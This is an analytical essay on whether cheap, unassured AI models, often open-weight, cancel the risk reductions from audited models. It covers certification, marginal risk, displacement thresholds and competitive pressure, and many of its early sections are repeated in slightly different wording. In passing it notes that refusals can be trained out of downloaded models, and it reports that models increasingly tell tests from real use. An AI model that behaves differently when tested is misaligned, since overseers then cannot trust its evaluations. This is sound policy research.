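# Do cheap, unassured AI models cancel the safety gains of assured ones?

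## What are assured and unassured models, and who uses each?

An assured model comes with evidence, from someone other than the seller, that the model and its protections against harmful use meet a stated standard. Models without such evidence are unassured. A hospital might sign a contract for a model that outside auditors have tested, and receive papers listing what they checked. A small software firm might download an unassured model for free, run it on rented machines at a fraction of the price, and trust that it is safe. Many banks, hospitals and governments want assured models, but it is unclear whether the total harm from AI falls when they get them, or whether misuse and dangerous abilities just move to unassured models.

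Real cases are less clear-cut than that pair. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, gave its first certificate for responsible AI to a New Jersey health system, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*. The commission's leaders designed the scheme for small rural clinics as well as large systems, according to Olsen (2026) in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* URAC, another accreditor, gave its first health care AI accreditations to three companies, according to Pennic (2026) in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*. These schemes concern how an organisation governs its AI. A hospital can hold the certificate and still know rather little about the model it uses, so the certificate alone doesn't make the model assured.

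Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, is one company that uses a cheaper model. Model costs cut its gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that other companies have made similar switches to cut costs. Most large firms are still only experimenting. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, describes the software company SmartBear testing which of its requests it could send to a downloaded model without losing quality.

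### What a firm downloads, and what it leaves behind

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly on examples until the model's output becomes useful. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and customers send text to the model and get text back through a service. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, which Hedlin (2026) lists in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Open-weight models are less open than their common label, "open source", suggests. Developers usually keep the training data and much of the code private, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point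 out in *Beyond the Binary*, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch.

Services mostly charge by the token, a chunk of text about three quarters of an English word long. Someone who runs a downloaded model pays for machines instead. The chips needed to run one large DeepSeek model in-house cost $256,000 or more in early 2025, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Most small firms would rent the machines by the hour, or pay a hosting company that runs the open model and also charges by the token.

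Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. A firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts or to work in a language its developer neglected. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. Solaiman and colleagues note that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions small enough to run on a personal computer. Both techniques are ordinary and useful, but a person can also fine-tune a model on harmful material, and distillation can carry some of a closed model's abilities into an open one without anybody stealing the weights.

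Safeguards against harmful use come in two kinds. Developers train some into the model itself, so that it refuses certain requests. The host adds others around the model by filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and banning offending accounts. A downloaded model includes only the trained-in refusals. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to add filters, and can often train the refusals away.

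### Open does not mean unassured

Four things can count as assurance: an audit, a certificate, a government test, or an enforceable safety case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines an audit as a formal review by either the organisation itself or an independent third party. Only a third-party audit provides outside evidence. The report defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The developer typically writes it, so it assures a buyer of very little unless a regulator or a contract can hold the developer to it.

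An assured model can still be unsafe. Auditors miss things, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. An unassured model isn't necessarily dangerous, since many small models that nobody has tried to certify could do little damage.

Whether a model is open or closed does not settle whether it is assured. Some developers let outsiders test an open model before they release it. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after safety evaluations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.AI staff helped to write that framework, so this is partly the developer's own account. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss for worst-case risks before release, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier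 Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) includes results from an outside group, SecureBio. Both are weak examples of assurance, because neither amounts to a certificate against a public standard.

Özcan and colleagues criticize Meta for releasing its most advanced open-weight models of early 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't oblige a seller to let anyone test it, either.

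| | Assured | Unassured |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | The hospital's contracted model, with an independent audit | A cheap chatbot service with only the seller's word for its safety |
| **Open-weight** | GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss, with some outside testing before release | Meta's early-2025 models; a modified copy that a stranger has uploaded |

Evidence about an open model also has to cover more than evidence about a closed one. A buyer of a closed service wants to know how it behaves as the host runs it. Tse and colleagues argue that assessors of an open model should ask what a skilled and well-funded person could get the model to do after fine-tuning it.

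Most available data sort models by open and closed, because anyone can check whether a model is available for download and there's no comparable register of assurance. Figures on open-weight use are therefore an imperfect proxy for unassured use. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that open models tend to interest businesses cutting costs at scale and those in heavily regulated fields, such as finance and health care, that want to keep their data on their own premises. The proxy would wrongly count a model as unassured if a bank downloaded it and paid for an independent test, and would wrongly count a cheap closed service that nobody has tested as assured. It's hard to say which error is bigger.

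### Three kinds of harm

Accidents hurt the buyer and the people the buyer is responsible for. For example, a hospital's model might misread a patient's notes, and a doctor might act on the mistake. The hospital has good reason to pay for a model that causes fewer accidents, and it benefits from the improvement whatever models others use. Flaws in open models are harder to fix. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a fix and hope that users install it. Tse and colleagues add that many applications are built on a few open models, so a flaw in one model can appear in every application that uses it.

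Misuse, by contrast, harms third parties. When someone uses a model to run a scam or make a fake sexual image of a classmate, the victim neither bought nor sold the model. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Better safeguards on an assured model prevent misuse only if the person would otherwise have used that model and has no adequate substitute. Auditing a hospital's model, for example, doesn't stop a scammer who would have used a different one anyway.

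The spread of dangerous capabilities can also be serious before anyone has used them. If a developer publishes weights that could help a novice make a pathogen, hosting sites can take the file down, but they can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't undo the release. The skill required to modify a model is only a partial barrier, since one capable team can modify it and re-upload it for people who couldn't do so themselves.

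Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption to the labour market. Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents. They leave out loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

### Marginal risk

If a downloaded model explains how to do something dangerous, and the same explanation is on Wikipedia, how much harm has the model added? Possibly none. That is the idea behind marginal risk: the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. The standard treatment comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An earlier policy brief had already urged people to think in these terms, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024)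 records, but Kapoor and colleagues turned the advice into a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

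They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence of criminals succeeding with open ones. They judged the marginal risk from fake intimate images to be considerable, because open image models let people with no expertise make sexual pictures of specific individuals, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and victims had already been harmed.

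The conclusion about software flaws is out of date. It was based on the models of early 2024 and explicitly assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were describing growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. I would therefore keep the method but redo the calculations.

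## What are assured and unassured models, and who uses each?

An assured model comes with evidence, from someone other than the seller, that the model and its protections against harmful use meet a stated standard. An unassured model comes with no such evidence. A hospital might sign a contract for a model that outside auditors have tested, and receive papers listing what they checked. A small software firm might download an unassured model for free, run it on rented machines at a fraction of the price, and trust that it is safe. Many banks, hospitals and governments want assured models, but it is unclear whether using them reduces the total harm from AI or just moves misuse and dangerous abilities to unassured models.

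Real cases are less clear-cut than that pair. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, gave its first certificate for responsible AI to a New Jersey health system (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). The scheme is meant for small rural clinics as well as large systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). Another accreditor, URAC, gave its first health care AI accreditations to three companies (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). These schemes concern how an organisation governs its AI. A certified hospital can still know little about the model it uses, so the certificate alone doesn't make the model assured.

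Companies that use cheap models include Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of what it paid for models. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model. Other companies have switched to Chinese models to cut costs, according to *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (Ruwitch, 2026). Many firms are still only experimenting. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes the software company SmartBear working out which of its requests it could profitably send to a downloaded model.

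### What a firm downloads, and what it leaves behind

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights on examples until its output becomes useful. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps that file, and customers send text to the model and get text back through a service. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Developers often withhold the training data or the full code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*,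 and nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch without those.

Services mostly charge by the token, a chunk of text worth about three quarters of an English word. Someone who runs a downloaded model pays for machines instead. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the chips needed to run one large DeepSeek model in-house at $256,000 or more in early 2025. A small firm would more likely rent machines by the hour, or pay a hosting company that runs the open model and also charges by the token.

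Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. A firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, or to work in a language its developer neglected. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Solaiman and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 model has distilled versions small enough to run on a personal computer. Both techniques are ordinary and useful, but a person can also fine-tune a model on harmful material, and distillation can transfer some of a closed model's abilities to an open one without anybody stealing the weights.

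Developers train some safeguards against harmful use into the model itself, so that it refuses certain requests. The host adds others by filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and banning offending accounts. A downloaded model includes only the trained-in refusals. Whoever runs it decides whether to add any filters, and can often train the refusals away.

### Open does not mean unassured

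An audit, a certificate, a government test or an enforceable safety case can count as assurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines an audit as a formal review by either the organisation itself or an independent third party. Only an independent audit is outside evidence. The report defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The developer typically writes it, so it assures a buyer of very little unless a regulator or a contract can hold the developer to it.

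An assured model can still be unsafe. Auditors miss things, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Unassured models aren't necessarily dangerous either, since many small models could do little damage, certified or not.

Both open and closed models can be assured or unassured. Some developers let outsiders test an open model before they release it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after safety evaluations. Z.AI staff helped to write that framework, so this is partly the developer's own account. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss for worst-case risks before release, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025)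 includes results from an outside group, SecureBio. These are weak examples of assurance, because neither model was certified against a public standard.

Meta released its most advanced models of early 2025 with open weights but, as Özcan and colleagues complain, published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. But keeping weights secret doesn't oblige a seller to let anyone test the model.

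| | Assured | Unassured |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | The hospital's contracted model, with an independent audit | A cheap chatbot service with only the seller's word for its safety |
| **Open-weight** | GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss, with some outside testing before release | Meta's early-2025 models; a modified copy that a stranger has uploaded |

Evidence about an open model also has to cover more than evidence about a closed one. A buyer of a closed service wants to know how it behaves as the host runs it. Tse and colleagues argue that assessors of an open model should ask what a skilled and well-funded person could get the model to do after fine-tuning its weights.

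Most available data sort models into open and closed rather than assured and unassured, because it is easier to check whether a model can be downloaded than to find out who has tested it. Figures on open-weight use are therefore a proxy for unassured use, and the proxy is wrong in both directions. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that open models tend to interest businesses cutting costs at scale and businesses in heavily regulated fields, such as finance and health care, that want to keep their data on their own premises. The proxy would count a bank that downloads a model and pays for an independent test of it as an unassured user, and would count a cheap closed service that nobody has tested as assured. It's hard to say which error is bigger.

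### Three kinds of harm

Accidents hurt the buyer and the people the buyer is responsible for. For example, a model might garble a patient's notes and a doctor might act on the error. The hospital has a strong reason to pay for a safer model, which would reduce its accidents regardless of what anyone else uses. Flaws are harder to fix in open models, because the developer can only publish a fix and hope that users install it, while the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Tse and colleagues add that when many applications rely on a few open models, a single flaw can appear in all of them.

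Misuse is different because it hurts third parties. When someone uses a model to run a scam or make a fake sexual image of a classmate, the victim neither bought nor sold the model. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Better safeguards on an assured model prevent misuse only if the person would otherwise have used that model and has no adequate substitute.

The spread of dangerous capabilities is also a worry, even before anyone uses them. If a developer publishes weights that could help a novice make a pathogen, hosting sites can take the file down but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The developer therefore can't reverse the release, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Lack of skill is only a partial barrier, since one capable team can modify a model and re-upload it for people who couldn't do so themselves.

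Bengio and colleagues divide the risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption to the labour market. Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents. They leave out loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse.

### Marginal risk

If a downloaded model explains something dangerous, and the same explanation is on Wikipedia, how much harm has the model added? Possibly none. That is the idea behind marginal risk: the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. The standard treatment comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An earlier policy brief had already urged people to think in these terms, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation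 Models* (2024) records, but Kapoor and colleagues turned the advice into a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
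6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images, because open image models let people with no expertise make sexual pictures of specific individuals, many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop, and the images had already harmed real people.

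The conclusion about software flaws was based on the models of early 2024 and on an explicit assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were describing growing evidence that AI was being used in real cyberattacks. The method is still good, but someone needs to redo the analysis.

How much risk a model adds also depends on the baseline. On a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two Chinese open models already performed about as well, so gpt-oss added very little on this test compared with what people could download that same month. It might still add a good deal of risk compared with web search alone.

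But every later developer can make the same argument. Bengio and colleagues use marginal risk as one way to assess open releases, but they warn that small increases can compound into a large one even when each looks acceptable. For example, if each release raised the existing risk by 2%, twenty releases would raise it by about 49%. These numbers are made up, and nobody has good real ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open models over closed ones as still unclear.

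### What open weights are good for

Kapoor and colleagues say their procedure can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits. Those benefits are substantial. A clinic that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to another company. It can keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas the developer of a closed model may retire a version its customers depend on. With enough use, running a model in-house can also cost less, even after paying for the hardware.

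Researchers also benefit from open weights, because some work on how models function internally requires them. A closed model's safeguards can get in the way of legitimate studies. Kapoor and colleagues describe a team that needed an unfiltered model to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech. With open weights, outsiders can look for flaws that the developer missed or didn't mention, and people who could never afford to train a large model can adapt one to their own language. Open weights also let more people control what a model may say, which developers of closed models otherwise do alone.

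Some of these benefits are smaller than enthusiasts suggest. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of research need training data as well as weights, and that open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply the chips. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Still, a clinic that switches from an audited service to a downloaded model may lose the audit but gain privacy for its patients, and an assessment of the switch should count both.

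## When would safer models at the top leave total risk unchanged or higher?

One clinic's switch from an audited service to a downloaded model changes the harm to expect from that clinic's use of AI. Total risk adds up the expected harm from everyone's use. With two tiers of model, assured and unassured, the sum has two terms:

total risk = (assured uses × expected harm per assured use) + (unassured uses × expected harm per unassured use)

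A "use" could be a request, a conversation or a token, as long as the unit is the same in both tiers. Expected harm is an average, so if one use in a million leads to a $5 million loss, the expected harm per use is $5.

People who model AI misuse already use longer versions of this calculation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempted attacks by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm if it does, then adds up the results for ten kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. In its nine attack scenarios, no single factor explained most of the harm that AI added, and the paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. The amount of unassured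 use is especially hard to measure because nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes their spread as difficult to track.

Even if assured models become safer, total risk could stay the same or rise for three reasons. Assurance might raise the price of assured models or restrict what they will do, so that some users switch to unassured ones (displacement). Unassured use might grow for unrelated reasons, such as falling prices (growth). Or cheap rivals might lead sellers of assured models to spend less on safety (competitive pressure). Displacement and competitive pressure are effects of one kind of model on the other, but growth isn't, so relaxing the standards for assured models might win back displaced users but wouldn't address growth.

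### How much use would have to move?

Take 100 uses of assured models. Let r0 be the expected harm per use before the models become safer, and r1 the harm per use afterwards. Let ru be the harm per use in the unassured tier, and d the share of the 100 uses that moves there. Harm from these uses starts at 100 × r0 and ends at 100 × [(1 − d) × r1 + d × ru]. Total risk falls if the second amount is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

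d < (r0 − r1) / (ru − r1)

The right-hand side is the break-even displacement. It equals the harm avoided on each use that stays, divided by the extra harm when a use leaves instead of staying.

In an invented example, if r0 is 10, r1 is 4 and ru is 12, the threshold is 6/8, so 75% of all assured use would have to move to unassured models before the gain disappeared. If ru is 40 instead, the threshold is 6/36, or about 17%. If unassured models do no more harm per use than assured ones did originally, no amount of displacement can raise total risk above its original level.

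With ru at 40, eliminating the assured models' risk by cutting r1 from 4 to 0 raises the threshold only from 17% to 25%. Cutting ru from 40 to 28, with r1 still at 4, would raise it by the same amount.

Anterola and colleagues provide figures we can use in the formula. They assign each way of releasing a model a multiplier for the cyber harm it enables: 1 for ordinary public access through a service, about 0.58 for a service with safety filters, and 2 for open weights. If we treat these multipliers as harm per use, adding filters to a public service reduces total harm as long as less than about 30% of the use moves to an equally capable open model. But the multipliers are their own guesses, and the threshold would be about 68% if the open-weight multiplier were 1.2 instead of 2.

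Climate economists have studied the same problem for much longer. When only some firms in an industry have to pay for their emissions, production can shift to the firms that don't. *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz, 2009) defines leakage as the rise in the exempt firms' emissions divided by the fall in the regulated firms' emissions. At 100% leakage, the rise equals the fall, which corresponds to break-even displacement. In the invented example, if 30% of use moves, leakage is 50% when ru is 12 and 167% when ru is 40.

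Most of the estimates that Ritz cites for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, lie between 5% and 40%, though one model that let factories relocate gave 50% to 130%. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2007) simulated a cap on emissions from California's electricity that exempted power stations in other states, whose extra emissions offset 62% to 65% of the cuts. These results all come from simulations, but they suggest that partial regulation usually reduces total emissions, often by much less than the regulated firms' own figures imply.

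Leakage also depends on how the regulated firms cut their emissions. Ritz estimates leakage of about 75% for European sheet steel if the regulated firms can cut emissions only by producing less. It can be far lower if they make their production much cleaner, because they then keep more of their customers. Similarly, an AI company that makes its model less error-prone gives customers a reason to stay, while one that reduces risk by refusing more requests may drive some away. Fear of losing access can also drive customers away. The US Commerce Department banned Anthropic's model Fable 5 and then reversed the decision. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the defence contractor Palantir afterwards urged its customers to use open-weight models, though this doesn't show how many did.

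### Growth in the cheap tier

Now suppose no users leave the assured models. Those models still handle 100 uses, and harm per use still falls from 10 to 4, but use of unassured models grows from 50 to 150, at a harm of 12 per use. These numbers are also invented.

| | Assured | Unassured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 50 × 12 = 600 | 1,600 |
| After, with safer assured models | 100 × 4 = 400 | 150 × 12 = 1,800 | 2,200 |
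| After, without them | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 150 × 12 = 1,800 | 2,800 |

Total risk rises from 1,600 to 2,200, but without assurance it would have reached 2,800. Someone who saw only the rise might wrongly conclude that assurance had failed, or even caused it. An extra 50 unassured uses would have cancelled the reduction of 600 that assurance achieved.

Separating growth from displacement requires knowing what the new users would have done otherwise. If all 100 extra uses would have gone to assured models had those stayed cheaper and less restrictive, the total without assurance would have been 200 × 10 + 50 × 12, or 2,600. Assurance would then have reduced the total by 400 instead of 600. The calculation should include these users even though they never joined the assured tier.

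Assured use might also grow, since people use more of a product when it becomes safer. Tobacco researchers have the same worry about snus, an oral tobacco much less harmful than cigarettes. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites an estimate that 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to cancel the health gain from one smoker switching to it. In the invented example, assured use would have to grow from 100 to 250 to cancel the fall from 10 to 4. Such growth needn't be bad. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching* points out that a cure for lung cancer would lead more people to smoke, but that this is no reason to oppose one.

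### Competitive pressure

The calculations so far assume r1 is fixed. But a seller losing customers to cheap rivals has less money for safety testing and more reason to release early, so r1 might be higher than 4.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a related effect among three leading AI companies. Each divides its computing power between making models more capable, safety research and serving customers, and each wants to be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline scenario, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut this to 63% if the companies kept to their old pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. They speed up because the prize for arriving early is as large as before, while each extra month of delay now removes slightly less danger. Across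 the cases in which Gan makes safety research more productive, the faster pace cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

If competition gave back 30% of the improvement from 10 to 4, r1 would be 5.8. Break-even displacement would fall from 75% to about 68% with ru at 12, and from 17% to about 12% with ru at 40. Applying Gan's result this way is a stretch, because Gan's model has three similar companies at the frontier and no cheap imitators. Gan also finds that openness could slow the race in an ideal case where every company published its findings on capabilities immediately. None could then get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. Real companies, however, publish late and keep much of their research private.

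Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that buy access to one AI provider's model and compete for customers. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't cover the full value of its safety work. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents cost the firms money. The result therefore offers some reassurance about a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not about misuse, which hurts third parties.

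At least one developer's safety rules allow for competitive pressure. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that OpenAI wrote its safety framework so that an assessment of competitors would make the company more willing to release dangerous capabilities.

### Why averages mislead

The break-even formula is right only if the uses that move are as harmful, on average, as the ones that stay. Suppose that 99 of the 100 assured uses do no harm, and one criminal's use accounts for all 1,000 units. Better safeguards would cut this to 400 if the criminal kept using the assured model, but the criminal switches to an unassured one and does 1,200 units of harm there. Total harm has risen by 20%, even though only 1% of use has moved, far below the 75% threshold. The assured sellers could still truthfully report that harm from their models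 had fallen to zero.

The share of use that moves to cheap, unassured models can also overstate the change in harm. If the customers who switch are thrifty firms drafting marketing emails, most of the use could move and harm would barely change.

Determined misusers are probably more likely than casual ones to switch to an unassured model. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from hosting sites stops many casual misusers, while motivated ones find another copy. Tse and colleagues say the largest open models take expertise to run and modify, so the risk from repurposing them comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

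Anterola and colleagues divide an estimated $500 billion a year of cybercrime damage among their ten kinds of attack. The more sophisticated kinds, from ransomware against large companies upwards, make up less than 0.1% of attempts but 48% of the damage. Yet when they estimate the *extra* damage from offering the public a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about 73% comes from more common attacks, such as phishing, by less skilled criminals. On those figures, safeguards that stop only casual criminals could still prevent a lot of harm. However, Anterola and colleagues chose the figures to fit the $500 billion total, so the split is an assumption.

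As cheap models become more capable, the average ru is also likely to rise. If 30% of use has moved to unassured models, harm from the original 100 uses is 36% lower than before when ru is 12, but no lower when ru is 24. The threshold falls when cheap models catch up, but would stay the same if harm per use rose in the same proportion in both tiers. Even if nobody moves, a rise in ru from 12 to 24 adds 600 units of harm from 50 existing unassured uses, as much as assurance saved on 100 assured uses.

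### What the formula leaves out

Some uses of AI models prevent harm, as when a defender finds and fixes a software flaw before an attacker exploits it. Averaging harm across all uses can obscure these benefits, and restricting a model can remove them.

The formula also leaves out whether anyone can undo a mistake. If a developer believes that ru is 12 and learns a year later that it is 40, the host of a cheap closed service can still step in, but an open-weight model keeps causing harm for as long as people find it useful. A one-year sum would be the same in both cases.

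Total risk could fall and still be too high. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion of extra harm a year as a reference point, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk. To stay below it, safeguards on a model like Mythos Preview would have to cut harm to about 1.5% of what ordinary public access would cause. They apply a multiplier of 2 for open weights, so harm would reach $1 billion from open-model use alone if 0.75% of the use moved to an equally capable open model.

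Adding up harms works well for scams, which happen repeatedly, but less well for a catastrophe that can happen only once. For that case, Gan adds up the companies' hazards to get a total, H, and sets the chance of catastrophe at 1 − e^(−H). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that better safety halves the hazard from assured models from 0.2 to 0.1. If unassured models pose no hazard, the chance of catastrophe falls from 18% to about 10%. If they pose a hazard of 1, it falls only from 70% to 67%. A safer assured model prevents the same number of scams however bad the unassured models are, but it reduces the chance of catastrophe less when unassured models are likely to cause one anyway.

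## Who pays for assurance, and does cheap competition reduce it?

Assured models get safer only if someone pays for the testing and safeguards. As an invented example, suppose a hospital faces a 2% chance each year that an error by its model costs it $5 million in court. An assured model that halves the chance saves the hospital $50,000 a year on average, so it should be willing to pay up to that much more each year for the model. Now suppose the seller also runs filters that keep scammers from using the same model, and that these save strangers $500,000 a year. The hospital would have no financial reason to pay for the filters, however much they saved strangers.

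Buyers therefore pay mostly to prevent accidents, and cheap models can't cancel much of that gain. Buyers have little reason to fund safeguards against misuse, whose benefit cheap models can cancel.

The law can make harm to other people expensive for the buyer. Connecticut's 2026 AI law, for example, covers employers that use AI in hiring. According to an April analysis of the bill by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), an employer accused of discrimination can't use the AI as a defence, but a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Boudjalis, in *Connecticut's New AI Law*, advises employers to audit their tools for bias and review their contracts with suppliers. The law therefore gives employers a reason to pay for evidence about a model's effect on applicants, who didn't buy it. It can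 do this because a rejected applicant knows which employer to complain about, whereas someone who loses money to a scam usually doesn't know which model, if any, the scammer used.

### Who asks for evidence

Governments could create a lot of demand for assurance by refusing to buy models without it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. Such requirements are probably not yet routine, since otherwise there would be no need to recommend them.

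Insurers have a similar interest, since those that pay for a client's AI accidents want to know how likely they are. But insurers have also asked governments about excluding AI losses from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly either way. An insurer that excludes a loss has no reason to demand an audit to prevent it. Even an insurer that covers AI accidents cares only about losses its client would have to pay for, so it won't ask about scams against strangers either.

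How much an audit would tell these buyers depends on its level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At the next level, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. The paper also warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain from more demand for audits, though this doesn't make them wrong about how weak current audits are.

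Certificates often cover procedures rather than results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried to cover both. They wrote interview questions for everyone involved in a system, from managers to the people it affects, and a scale for rating each stage of its development. They tried the method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They found problems specific to each system, but they don't try to show that better procedures cause better results, which is what a buyer would most like to know.

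Connecticut is about to test a more formal arrangement. Its new law includes a pilot scheme for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI models meet a standard for preventing harm. The pilot starts on July 1, 2027, according to the auditing firm BABL AI, and participation is voluntary, according to Fathom, a group that supports the idea. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis, which predates the bill's passage, describes how it would work:

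- The state's consumer protection commissioner can approve up to five organisations. Each one proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it.
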